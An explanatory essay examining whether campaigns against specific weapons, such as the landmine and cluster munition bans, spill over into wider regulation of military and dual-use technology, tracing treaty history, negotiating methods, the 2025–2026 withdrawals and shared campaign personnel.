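# Do campaigns against specific weapons lead to wider regulation of technology?

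## What are the weapons bans, and what would count as spillover?

Between 1972 and 2008, states negotiated treaties against five kinds of weapon: biological weapons, chemical weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Campaigners and a large group of governments are now seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons. Each of these efforts targets a class of weapon and leaves most of the related technology alone. The ban on blinding lasers, for instance, does not restrict laser surgery or the lasers armies use to measure distance.

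Many supporters of narrow bans expect wider benefits from them. A campaign trains lawyers and organisers, produces treaty language and gets the public used to the idea that governments can give up a weapon, which could make later regulation easier to win. Spillover is the effect of one campaign or ban on the regulation of something it did not cover. Sceptics fear crowding out, in which a narrow measure reduces the attention, money, political will or legal room available for a wider one. The disagreement matters most for dual-use technology, which here includes any technology, material or knowledge with both peaceful and military or harmful uses. A steel fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or anthrax, and a rule that covers only weapons does not settle who may own a fermenter.

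### The legal background

International humanitarian law limits how armies may fight, including which weapons they may use. Its general principles apply to all weapons. *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, a unit in a European online course on arms control, explains that these principles forbid attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians relative to the military gain, and weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Governments apply the principles case by case and often disagree, for example about how much suffering counts as unnecessary. A treaty against a particular weapon settles that argument for the states that ratify it, but its specific provisions do not bind other states.

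Disarmament law, in the narrow sense, controls who may make, keep or transfer weapons. Most of the bans combine such controls with limits on use, so Docherty (2010), in *Ending Civilian Suffering*, sorts the treaties by purpose instead. In her account, the biological and chemical weapons conventions mainly served the security of states. The landmine and cluster munition treaties belong to humanitarian disarmament, which aims to prevent and repair human suffering more than to balance the power of states. Their obligations reflect this aim, since members must clear contaminated land and help survivors as well as give up the weapon. Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher who took part in the cluster munition negotiations, sees a general movement from security towards humanitarian aims, though she grants that the lines sometimes blur.

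The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, mixes the two purposes. States adopted it in Geneva in 1980 as a framework treaty, in which the convention sets general rules on scope and procedure and separate protocols cover particular weapons, including mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons and, since 1995, blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

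### The six cases

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of biological weapons and poison gas in war, but not their manufacture. When diplomats returned to the subject in 1968, they took up biological weapons first because these raised fewer political difficulties than chemical ones. The United States helped the talks progress in 1969 by renouncing biological weapons and starting to destroy its stocks, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

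Chemical weapons, such as mustard gas and nerve agents, injure or kill by poisoning. States proposed draft treaties from the 1970s onwards, and the United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated with each other, but states agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 1993, after the Cold War. The convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a permanent body in The Hague with its own inspectors, which none of the other bans has.

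Both conventions use the general purpose criterion, which bans a substance according to the purpose for which someone holds it. A vaccine laboratory may lawfully hold a toxin that would be banned in a weapons programme. The conventions can therefore cover new substances without amendment while leaving peaceful uses lawful. Both conventions also concern civilian laboratories and factories, because officials have to look there to find out what a substance is for.

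Blinding laser weapons permanently destroy their targets' eyesight. Sweden, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based guardian of humanitarian law, pressed for a ban, and the members of the CCW adopted one in 1995 as the convention's fourth protocol. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind. Other military lasers remain lawful, even if they may blind someone by accident.

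An anti-personnel landmine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or comes near, and it can do so long after the fighting has ended. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, worked with Canada and other willing governments to conclude the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. They negotiated it outside the usual forums, in what is known as the Ottawa process. Landmine Monitor (2025), the coalition's yearly report, counted 166 member states. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left in December 2025, followed by Finland and Poland in early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians, according to campaign figures reported by the Associated Press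 in *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter small submunitions over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode on landing and then act like landmines. Armies used cluster munitions in Kosovo, Afghanistan, Iraq and Lebanon. Norway and a second coalition of campaigners then led the Oslo process, a negotiation on the Ottawa model, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008.

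An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The coalition Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC want a binding treaty, and members of the CCW have discussed these weapons for more than ten years. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the convention's 128 members from authorising treaty negotiations that November. The members instead gave an expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, starting in 2027, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The draft's subject does not include decision-support systems, which are software that helps people choose targets or plan attacks but does not itself release a weapon.

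| Weapon | Instrument | What it forbids | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production, stockpiling, transfer (the 1925 Geneva Protocol covers use) | No inspectorate |
| Chemical | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Use, development, production, stockpiling, transfer | International inspectorate in The Hague |
| Blinding lasers | CCW Protocol IV, 1995 | Use and transfer | No inspectorate |
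| Anti-personnel landmines | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Use, production, stockpiling, transfer | No inspectorate; states report yearly and campaigners publish their own monitoring |
| Cluster munitions | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Use, production, stockpiling, transfer | As for landmines |
| Autonomous weapons | None yet; drafting in the CCW, 2027–2028 | Nothing yet | Undecided |

### Three levels of spillover

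If the campaign against autonomous weapons succeeds, it could spill over at three levels. The nearest is other weapons, where the same diplomats and campaigners might use procedures they already know to seek rules for armed drones that a person still controls. The next is all military use of the technology, which would mean rules for decision-support systems and surveillance as well as for weapons. The furthest is civilian or dual-use technology, where spillover might include a licensing scheme for image-recognition software, regardless of who buys it.

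Success at one level is weak evidence of success at another, because different people have to agree. A new weapons treaty needs roughly the same people as the last one, who are arms control diplomats, defence ministries and a few dozen campaign groups. Rules for civilian technology also involve trade and health ministries, parliaments, and companies with products to sell, most of which have had no reason to deal with disarmament treaties. Even if the landmine ban helped produce the cluster munition ban, that would not show that either contributed to the regulation of biotechnology.

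Two other effects of a ban are easy to confuse with spillover. First, a ban can affect states that never joined it. Garcia (2015), in *Humanitarian security regimes*, argues that the stigma around a prohibited weapon restrains these states too, and quotes a Geneva activist who said of governments that stay out that "the treaty will join them." This effect, if it exists, still concerns the banned weapon rather than other technology. Second, a ban can cover civilian activity by design, as when inspectors under the chemical convention visit commercial plants. This becomes spillover when controls go beyond what the convention requires, for instance when a government uses the convention's lists of chemicals in a law about something else.

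### How a narrow ban could help a wider one

The theory of spillover comes from sociology. In *Social Movement Spillover*, Meyer and Whittier (1994) studied how the women's movement influenced the American peace movement of the 1980s. They argued that social movements grow out of one another, work in coalition, and affect each other indirectly by changing the culture and politics around them. The peace movement adopted feminist arguments about militarism, as well as feminist tactics and ways of running meetings. Meyer and Whittier traced this influence through alliances between organisations, overlapping communities of activists, individuals who worked in both movements, and changes the women's movement had already made to the political setting.

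Weapons campaigns fit this account fairly well, except that they aim at agreements between governments, so influence can spread through treaty texts and official bodies as well as through activists.

The most concrete route for spillover is through trained people, who can use what they learned briefing delegations or drafting definitions for one weapon when they work on another. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, draws on interviews with fourteen campaigners and found that most work on several disarmament issues at once. The guide also recommends that campaigns hire shared staff and exchange lessons more systematically, which suggests that expertise passes between campaigns less consistently than the overlap in people implies.

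Negotiating methods can spread as well. Garcia describes how the landmine and cluster munition bans both came about outside existing multilateral forums, through unconventional channels that amounted to a new form of diplomacy. The method is simple to copy. Governments that already want a ban set a deadline, let campaigners take part and go ahead without the states that would have used a veto. But the largest military powers may stay away, and regulation of a technology that a few powerful countries dominate may achieve little if those countries don't join.

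Legal precedent gives later campaigns wording and arguments. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), a study of the landmine campaign, the political scientist Richard Price used the word "grafting" for the way campaigners attach a new norm to one that people already accept. Opponents of landmines presented the weapon as a breach of the old rule that protects civilians from attack, and likened it to poison gas, which most people already found abhorrent. Grafting takes deliberate persuasion, but it also depends on which norms already exist, so each successful ban gives later campaigners another norm to build on. Treaty clauses can work in a similar way. According to the Harvard clinic, the cluster munition convention's rules on help for victims have influenced how people read similar rules in other treaties.

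Grafting a new norm onto an existing one only works when the two issues are similar, however, which limits its reach. An autonomous weapon that attacks people is recognisably like a landmine, but a decision-support system is less so. A norm against killing civilians indiscriminately is little help in deciding who may publish the genetic sequence of a virus.

A ban may also leave behind a permanent institution, with staff and a budget that outlast the campaign and a yearly meeting where campaigners can raise the next problem. The CCW already existed when governments wanted to deal with blinding lasers and, later, autonomous weapons. Both times it required consensus, so an existing institution can make new rules easier or harder to agree on, depending on who objects.

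Public awareness is the vaguest of the routes. Someone who learns that governments banned one cruel weapon may think it natural for them to control another, or may come to distrust a technology in general. Either would count as spillover if it led to regulation. But attitudes change for many reasons, and sympathy for mine victims may not turn into support for rules on software.

### How it could hinder

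Attention and money are finite, so sociologists who study how movements gather resources would expect one movement's growth to draw supporters and funds away from others. In disarmament, much depends on gatekeepers, established organisations whose choice to adopt or ignore an issue strongly affects whether others campaign on it. If Human Rights Watch spends a decade on one weapon, a rival issue may never find an equally influential sponsor. The pressure is greater when budgets shrink, and the Harvard clinic reports that global funding for humanitarian actors fell by more than 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Such a general cut is a reason to expect campaigns to compete, but it does not show that one campaign took another's share.

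A partial win can make people complacent. Ministers who have signed a treaty may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and donors and journalists may move on. Even a well-designed ban carries this risk, because campaigns tend to deal with the easiest part of a problem first, and winning removes some of the anger that might have helped them deal with the rest.

Banning one weapon could also legitimate others, by making those left out of the ban seem more acceptable. An army that has given up cluster munitions can present its other bombs as the humane alternative. Garcia reports a related criticism, that separate initiatives against particular weapons may defeat the larger goal of reducing arms while great powers either gain from the new treaties or decline to ratify them. She answers that the bans create norms with force well beyond the states that joined. This is a fair reply to anyone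 who thinks the treaties are meaningless, but it doesn't address the worry about legitimation, since a powerful norm against one weapon can still make others seem more acceptable.

The last route is through exemptions. Legislators who write a general law on a technology may leave out its military uses on the grounds that disarmament diplomats are handling them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military purposes. But an exemption alone is not evidence of crowding out, because governments want to keep control of their defence policy and might have insisted on such a clause even if no weapons campaign had ever existed.

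### Telling spillover from coincidence

A claim of spillover has to meet three conditions. The effect must come after the ban, or at least after the campaign for it had begun to have results. People, text, money or an institution must have traceably passed from one to the other. And rival explanations must be weaker. Claims of crowding out have to meet the same conditions, so showing that a wider measure failed after a narrow one succeeded is not enough.

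The history of the biological and chemical conventions shows why the first two conditions are not enough. The 1972 biological convention committed its members to work towards a ban on chemical weapons, and Docherty describes states putting forward proposals prompted by that clause. The biological convention therefore came first, and its text links it to the later ban. Yet the chemical convention came twenty-one years later, and states reached agreement only after the Soviet Union had opened up under glasnost and the Cold War had ended. The clause probably helped to keep the subject on the agenda, but it would be a stretch to credit it with the treaty.

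A critic could draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. Governments had separated biological from chemical weapons to get the easier ban first, and the chemical ban then took another two decades, which looks like complacency after a partial win. But this argument needs evidence that a joint treaty was within reach around 1970, and chemical weapons were more contentious from the start.

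The end of the Cold War is the most troublesome rival explanation, because it can make unconnected treaties look as if each encouraged the next. The chemical convention, the laser protocol and the Mine Ban Treaty arrived within five years of one another. Docherty credits the political opening at the end of the Cold War with both the completion of the chemical treaty and the rise of humanitarian disarmament. If superpower rivalry had been holding back several agreements, its end would have let them go ahead at about the same time, even if no negotiator had learned from any other.

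A common cause can also make it look as if the failure of one ban has spread to another. Lithuania has left both the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the Mine Ban Treaty. One exit may have made the other easier, but security concerns could explain both without any influence between them. Lithuania cited national security for leaving each treaty, and the states leaving the mine treaty gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason.

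One way to distinguish spillover from a common cause is to look for details that the common cause cannot explain, such as the same clause in two treaties or the same lawyer in two delegations. Timing can also help. Governments negotiated the cluster munition convention in 2007 and 2008, in the aftermath of the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks, so the hopeful political climate that followed the Cold War in the 1990s explains it less well than it explains the mine ban. Even a copied clause shows only that the drafters had read the earlier treaty, not whether they could have written their own without it.

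Sociologists have met the same problem. Debra Minkoff observed in 1997 that both scholars and the public assumed that the American civil rights movement had set off a wave of other movements. She thought the idea plausible, but nobody had systematically modelled it. Ring-Ramirez and Earl warn in *Spillover Through Shared Agendas* that nearly all research on spillover begins by selecting movements that the researcher already expects to have influenced one another. Anyone who starts from landmines and cluster munitions does the same. The remedy is to look also at cases where spillover should have happened but apparently did not, such as incendiary weapons. These have had their own CCW protocol since 1980, the organisations that fought landmines know its weaknesses well, and according to the Harvard clinic Russia has blocked even a discussion of it.

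## Did the landmine ban make later arms treaties easier to win?

If narrow bans lead to wider ones, the effect should be most likely to appear among conventional weapons in the years after the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Governments went on to agree a ban on cluster munitions, a treaty on the arms trade, a ban on nuclear weapons and a political declaration on the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities. Margarita Petrova's *Humanitarian Arms Control I* describes the landmine negotiations as a model for several later ones. There is good evidence that they influenced how governments negotiated, but weaker evidence that they influenced what governments agreed to.

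### How the Ottawa process worked

The process grew out of the failure of talks in the CCW to produce a total ban. In 1992 six organisations, several of which worked in countries full of mines, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The CCW was the obvious forum for a ban because it already had a protocol on mines. Campaigners persuaded France to call a review conference, and talks opened in the autumn of 1995. By May 1996 the members had agreed on stricter rules for recording and marking minefields, a ban on mines that detectors cannot find, and mechanisms that disarm some mines after a time. A total ban had no chance because it needed every member's consent. The talks were still useful to campaigners, who lobbied delegates and got to know sympathetic officials.

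Some governments had already acted alone. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, Belgium banned them by law in March 1995, and Canada suspended their use, production and trade in January 1996. Canada then brought the willing governments together at a strategy conference in Ottawa in October 1996, attended by 50 states and 24 observers, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). At the end of the conference, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return within fourteen months to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated.

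Canada coordinated a core group of small and medium-sized states, including Austria, Norway, Mexico and South Africa, which worked closely with the campaign and the ICRC. States drafted the treaty at conferences in Austria, Belgium and finally Norway. Meanwhile, regional meetings in places as far apart as Mozambique and Turkmenistan gathered support among countries with mines in the ground. At one African summit in May 1997, 25 governments committed to signing. When the final negotiation opened that September, a hesitant government faced a large bloc of states that had already made up their minds.

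The last element was the organisers' refusal to bargain with the United States, which wanted exceptions for its own security needs and would have preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that works by consensus. The organisers had replaced consensus with majority voting and made no concessions. 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. Its one real allowance for military needs is that it doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines.

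Rutherford (1999) listed the usual features of arms talks at the time: international organisations convened them, major powers promoted them, only states took part, delegates decided by consensus, and the talks could last for decades. The Ottawa process offered an alternative on each point. Some of these alternatives revived older practice, since before the Second World War governments mostly made humanitarian law by majority decision, and great powers sometimes didn't join the resulting treaties.

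The choice of weapon also helped. The simplest mines cost about three dollars, and the campaign found retired officers who were willing to call them unreliable and of little strategic value. Manufacturers also offered little resistance. Erickson (2017), in *Changing History*, a study of the landmine, cluster munition and arms trade treaties, notes that producers expected to earn more from clearing mines than from selling them. She also observes that the large states outside the process seemed disinclined to block it, because the initiative was popular and the weapon mattered little to them. Even if later campaigns copied the procedure, they could not count on a target that armies valued so little.

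### Why cluster munitions had to wait

Cluster munitions had been on the same agenda as landmines since the 1970s. Seven states, led by Sweden, proposed a ban in 1974, but only thirteen states supported it by 1976. Its sponsors dropped it in favour of less ambitious proposals that became part of the CCW. The subject came up again in the early 1990s, when campaigners were organising against mines. According to Erickson, the campaigners left cluster munitions out because they feared that some states would withdraw if the campaign covered both weapons.

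The landmine campaign crowded out cluster munitions deliberately and temporarily, and campaigners' fear of losing support was reasonable. When cluster munitions were negotiated a decade later, Australia, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom resisted a comprehensive ban until the end, although all four had strongly supported the landmine treaty. If campaigners had insisted on banning both weapons in 1996, they might have lost some of the governments whose support made the landmine ban respectable.

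During the delay, however, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands used cluster munitions in Kosovo in 1999, and American and British forces used them in Iraq in 2003. An earlier ban would probably not have bound the United States, but Britain and the Netherlands did eventually join the cluster munition convention. The case for calling the delay a mistake depends on whether they would have joined a combined treaty in 1997, which is impossible to know.

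### What the Oslo process copied

Campaigners began to organise against cluster munitions in 1999 and 2000, prompted by the weapons' use in Kosovo and Chechnya and encouraged by the landmine treaty. They first went to the CCW, which in 2003 produced a protocol on clearing up unexploded ordnance that did not restrict the use of cluster munitions. Several organisations then founded the Cluster Munition Coalition. In the summer of 2006 Israel fired large numbers of the weapons into southern Lebanon, and that autumn 30 states asked the CCW for a mandate to negotiate. The CCW's members failed to agree on one, and Norway announced a separate process the same month.

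From there the organisers closely followed the steps of the Ottawa process. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007. A core group that included Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand worked with the coalition and the ICRC. Drafting conferences alternated with regional ones, and no single government had a veto. States adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008 and returned to Oslo to sign it in December.

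The Convention on Cluster Munitions borrowed from the text of the Mine Ban Treaty. Article 20 of both conventions requires six months' notice for withdrawal and prevents an exit from taking effect while the departing state is at war. The end of the Cold War cannot explain such a specific match.

Campaigners also borrowed the argument against landmines, calling unexploded submunitions "de facto landmines", which made it awkward for governments that had banned landmines to defend cluster munitions. But many armies saw cluster munitions as useful, and sceptical governments proposed that the treaty allow models with submunitions that destroyed themselves if they failed to explode. The makers of one such submunition, which Israel had used in Lebanon, gave its failure rate as 1 to 2 per cent. A 2007 study by Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern found a rate close to 10 per cent, and Petrova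 credits the study with ending the attempt to exempt weapons solely because they had a self-destruct device.

Sceptics won a narrower exemption, for weapons that carry only a few submunitions and meet several technical conditions. Erickson sees this as the kind of concession to military powers that the Ottawa organisers had refused to make. Petrova puts more weight on what the sceptics gave up. Britain and others eventually ratified a treaty that banned every cluster munition they owned, including recent purchases, because they had accepted a humanitarian approach early on and could not find a respectable way to back out.

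The Oslo process, which banned cluster munitions, took about as long as the Ottawa process, which banned landmines. The landmine campaign took five years from its founding to an agreed treaty, and the Cluster Munition Coalition took four and a half. The negotiations themselves lasted eleven months for landmines and fifteen for cluster munitions. The landmine precedent seems to have let campaigners win a harder case in about the same time.

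### Three later agreements

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. Campaign groups had chosen small arms as their next target after landmines, and in 2005 Britain and other governments widened the proposal to cover major weapons. A ban was never realistic, because armies and police forces everywhere depend on guns. The treaty also drew less public interest than the landmine ban, because export licensing rules are harder to campaign on than mines that maim children.

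The organisers of the Arms Trade Treaty gave up the central feature of the Ottawa method, which was to proceed without the major powers. They believed the treaty would lack legitimacy without at least one of the two largest exporters, the United States and Russia, so they waited until Washington dropped its opposition in late 2009. To keep US support, they negotiated under UN consensus rules, left out transfers to armed groups and gave each government wide discretion in applying the export criteria. Iran, North Korea and Syria then used the consensus rule to block the text in March 2013. Its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority to adopt it, and it passed in April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

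Diplomats had already used that last manoeuvre to rescue the nuclear test ban treaty in September 1996, a month before Axworthy issued his invitation. It may therefore not be a lesson learned from Ottawa, though it looks like one. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but, despite the concessions made to it, told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to become a member.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed the original pattern more closely. In 2010 the ICRC called for an end to nuclear weapons, and Norway and Switzerland got a sentence about the weapons' humanitarian consequences into the final document of a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted meetings on what a nuclear explosion would do to people and the environment. In December 2014 Austria called on governments to "fill the legal gap". The General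 Assembly recommended negotiations in 2016, and 122 states voted for the finished treaty in July 2017. Petrova links the initiative directly to the cluster munition ban, through experience from the Oslo process and partnerships between campaigners and officials that outlasted it.

The nuclear treaty bans possession as well as use, and it makes no concessions to the states that have the weapons. None of them has joined. Even Norway has stayed out. It is a member of NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence.

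The most recent agreement, the 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, covers artillery, rockets and aircraft bombs, which remain lawful. Governments that endorse it promise to adopt policies restricting their use where civilians would suffer, to collect data on the harm and to give humanitarian workers access to victims. This declaration also has some links to the cluster munition convention. Ireland, which had hosted the convention's final negotiation, led the consultations on the declaration, and campaigners thought the idea of "indiscriminate area effects" in the convention's definition could apply to other weapons. Yet the declaration came eleven years after the campaign network was founded, and it is not legally binding. The United States, Britain and France all endorsed it.

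| Agreement | Scope | Legal force | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Total ban on anti-personnel mines | Binding | 162 members (November 2026) |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Total ban within a detailed definition | Binding | 112 members (2026) |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Conditions on exports, no weapon banned | Binding, with wide national discretion | 90 members in 2017, more than 110 by 2024 |
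| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Total ban on nuclear weapons | Binding | 70 members (September 2024) |
| Declaration on explosive weapons, 2022 | Promises to restrict use in populated areas | Political only | 87 endorsements (2024) |

### Did the agreements grow weaker?

Erickson argues that the landmine treaty gave later campaigns a model, strategies and momentum, but that the agreements that followed grew weaker. She explains the decline with two kinds of power. Control power comes from armies, money and voting rights, and protean power is what smaller actors gain by improvising when the situation is uncertain. In the 1990s the smaller actors surprised the large states. After the attacks of September 2001, those states were more determined to keep their military options, and they had also seen the Ottawa method at work. Where new technology offered a way around a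 rule, as with cluster munitions, they were willing to accept a fairly strong treaty. They had no such way around export controls, so they weakened the text of that agreement.

Some American critics objected to the process that produced the landmine ban as well as to the treaty. *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged the United States to shun both and to pursue arms control through "serious diplomacy". Campaigners who used the process again could expect opposition to it, whatever weapon they wanted to ban.

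Erickson's account fits the arms trade best. The cluster munition convention is weaker than the landmine treaty in its membership and in a clause that lets members join military operations with states that still use the weapon, but its duties towards people are stronger. The landmine treaty calls for help to victims only from states "in a position to do so", while the cluster munition convention requires its members to provide it and to report on what they have done. It also encourages states that used cluster munitions in the past to help clear them from other members' territory, which the landmine treaty did not do.

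The nuclear ban fits a steady decline in strictness less well, since it is as absolute as the landmine treaty and came twenty years later. The later cases seem to reflect a choice each group of organisers had to make between a strict text and the participation of powerful states. The arms trade organisers chose participation, while the nuclear organisers chose strictness, as the landmine campaign had. The landmine campaign gave up less by doing so, because many of the military powers that refused to join largely complied with the ban anyway.

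Later campaigns may also have achieved less simply because campaigners started with the easiest weapon. Cluster munitions are more useful to armies than mines, the arms trade supports states' foreign policies, and nuclear weapons are central to the defence of the states that have them. The major powers would probably have resisted each successive treaty harder even if they had learned nothing from Ottawa. Erickson recognises these differences in military value, but with so few cases it is hard to say how much of the decline they explain and how much is due to the major powers' adaptation.

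### Were the 1990s simply unusually open?

Even if all of this is true, the end of the Cold War may have done more than the landmine ban to bring about the later treaties.

The record of the 1970s supports this view. Sweden and the ICRC were already worried about mines and cluster munitions, and experts meeting in 1973 discussed prohibiting some uses of mines. These efforts achieved very little because the superpowers disagreed and their allies had little reason to oppose them. Two decades later, a similar coalition succeeded. Erickson accepts that the change in world politics was necessary, but she points out that campaigners also had far better evidence by then, since the scale of the harm only became clear in the 1980s.

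Some of the agreements said to have followed the landmine ban probably owe more to the favourable political climate of the 1990s than to the ban itself. Petrova lists the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court among the agreements that followed the ban's model, but a UN committee had been preparing that statute since early 1996, before the Ottawa process existed. The two negotiations then ran in parallel, and governments and campaigners in both could benefit from the same climate.

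The early history of arms export controls offers some evidence that the landmine ban helped. Conditions for controls were very favourable after the Gulf War of 1991, because the Cold War was ending and the public was angry about the weapons Iraq had bought in the previous decade. Yet the only results were a voluntary UN register of arms transfers, which did not cover prices or set criteria for exports, and a round of talks among the five permanent members of the Security Council that broke down. Erickson attributes the meagre result partly to the absence of the coalitions and strategies that later developed around landmines. The comparison is imperfect, because arms exports are a harder subject than mines, but it suggests that favourable political conditions were not enough.

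The Oslo process on cluster munitions is the stronger test, because it came after that hopeful period and concerned a more valuable weapon. It succeeded using a procedure, a legal argument and treaty clauses taken from the Ottawa landmine ban. Other factors also helped, notably the war in Lebanon. Erickson adds that the United States was so unpopular in the late 2000s that its opposition may have carried less weight than usual. These circumstances can explain why governments wanted to act on cluster munitions in 2006, but not why Norway had a tested way to do so within weeks of the failure in Geneva.

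The inference that the landmine ban helped is weaker for the later agreements. The nuclear ban has a documented connection to Oslo, but it has not yet led any state to disarm. Governments set aside much of the Ottawa method when they negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for stronger rules on incendiary weapons since 2009 without result, even though the method was available throughout. Ottawa and Oslo each needed a government willing to host treaty talks outside the existing forum and accept the diplomatic consequences, and a precedent does not ensure that such a government will be found.

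### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Leaving one weapons ban could make it easier to leave another, just as one ban may help bring about another. Lithuania decided to leave the cluster munition convention in July 2024 and gave formal notice that September, and its exit took effect on 6 March 2025. According to the ICRC, no state had previously withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) reported that at least 47 countries condemned the decision.

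On 18 March, twelve days after the exit took effect, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later. The last of the five exits, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026. Their shared reason, as quoted by the Associated Press, was the "security situation in our region". Ukraine has not left, and Article 20 prevents it from completing a withdrawal while at war. It instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow.

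By late November 2026, five countries had left the mine treaty and three had recently joined: Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga. The cluster munition convention has lost only Lithuania and gained Vanuatu. Mines Action Canada counts 112 members and 12 states that have signed but not ratified. However, a working paper for the 2026 review conference of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) lists slower accession among the treaty's problems, along with Lithuania's withdrawal and the continued use of the weapon.

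Some opponents of the withdrawals fear that leaving one weapons treaty will lead to leaving others. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence*, a post on a political science blog, treats Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions convention as the next step after the landmine exits and raises the possibility of withdrawals from the chemical or biological weapons treaties. The post has the order wrong, since the cluster exit came first, but the concern is worth considering. No government had left a humanitarian treaty before Lithuania did, and a year later five had.

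There is still a strong case that Russia's war was the common cause. Six NATO members share a land border with Russia, and five of them left the mine treaty. Four of those five, Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland, had never joined the cluster munition convention, so they could not have copied Lithuania's exit from it. They had kept cluster munitions available throughout, and their decision about mines extended that existing caution. *Russian Aggression Has Consequences*, a May 2025 analysis by the Public International Law & Policy Group, also attributes the Baltic and Polish decisions to the threat from Russia.

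Norway, the sixth NATO member with a Russian border, helped to lead the negotiation of both treaties and has stayed in them, so a border with Russia did not make withdrawal inevitable. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, but no country left either treaty for three years, so something else must have changed by 2025. Possible explanations are Lithuania's example, the performance of Russian minefields against Ukrainian attacks, which some military analysts admired, and American policy. The United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, and decided in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines as well.

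The joint announcement shows that the landmine exits were connected. Four governments acting together shared the criticism that Lithuania had faced alone, and Finland acted only after they had. The evidence linking the cluster munition exit to the landmine exits is mostly their timing and Lithuania's part in both. Cabinet papers or parliamentary debates in which Polish or Finnish ministers cited the earlier exit as a reason would be much better evidence. Until such records turn up, it is safer to conclude that the war gave these states their motive and that Lithuania may have made it politically easier to act on it.

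The two treaties now share critics. *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a paper from the British think tank Policy Exchange, asks in its subtitle whether Britain can still afford them. Its foreword argues that the trouble with both weapons was always reckless use by powers such as Russia, which signed neither treaty. Campaigners had spent years persuading governments that a cluster munition was a kind of landmine, so anyone who accepts that comparison and then decides that mines are necessary can use the same argument against the cluster munition ban. Britain remains a member of both treaties for now.

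## Who carried experience from one campaign to the next?

When Norway started a separate process on cluster munitions in 2006, it could rely on organisations that had already run one such campaign together. *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) traces these organisations and their staff through six disarmament campaigns. It is the most direct evidence that spillover happens through trained people, but it also gives reasons to expect those people to keep working on weapons or closely related issues.

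### Six campaigns with overlapping leaders

The two Cambridge researchers began with the lists of partners on each campaign's website. They counted the links between the partners' websites and used software to score how central each organisation was. They then interviewed people at the high-scoring organisations, asked them who else mattered, and reconstructed careers from campaign documents and from LinkedIn and Facebook profiles.

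| Campaign | Began | Who led it |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 1992 | Six founding organisations |
| Small arms | 1998 | Eight founders, including Amnesty, Oxfam and Pax Christi, which had done little security work before joining the landmine campaign |
| Cluster munitions | 2003 | The landmine steering committee plus the Dutch peace organisation PAX |
| Nuclear weapons | 2007 | Doctors' and women's peace groups, joined in 2012 by leaders of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns |
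| Explosive weapons in towns | 2011 | Ten organisations, all closely involved in earlier coalitions |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | Eight organisations, seven of them from the landmine campaign or led by people who were |

In the nuclear campaign, the organisations that joined the leadership in 2012 had higher centrality scores than the founders. Existing relationships seem to have mattered more than experience with the weapon, since several members of the first steering committee on autonomous weapons had never worked on such weapons.

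Website links are a rough measure, though. They take almost no effort to add, and they are a poor guide to the early 1990s, when few campaign groups had a website. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had the highest score in the autonomous weapons campaign, yet in June 2017 its disarmament site mentioned "killer robots" 28 times and "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times. Asking central people to name others will also tend to produce a small group. The committee lists and the careers are better evidence because they do not depend on the scores.

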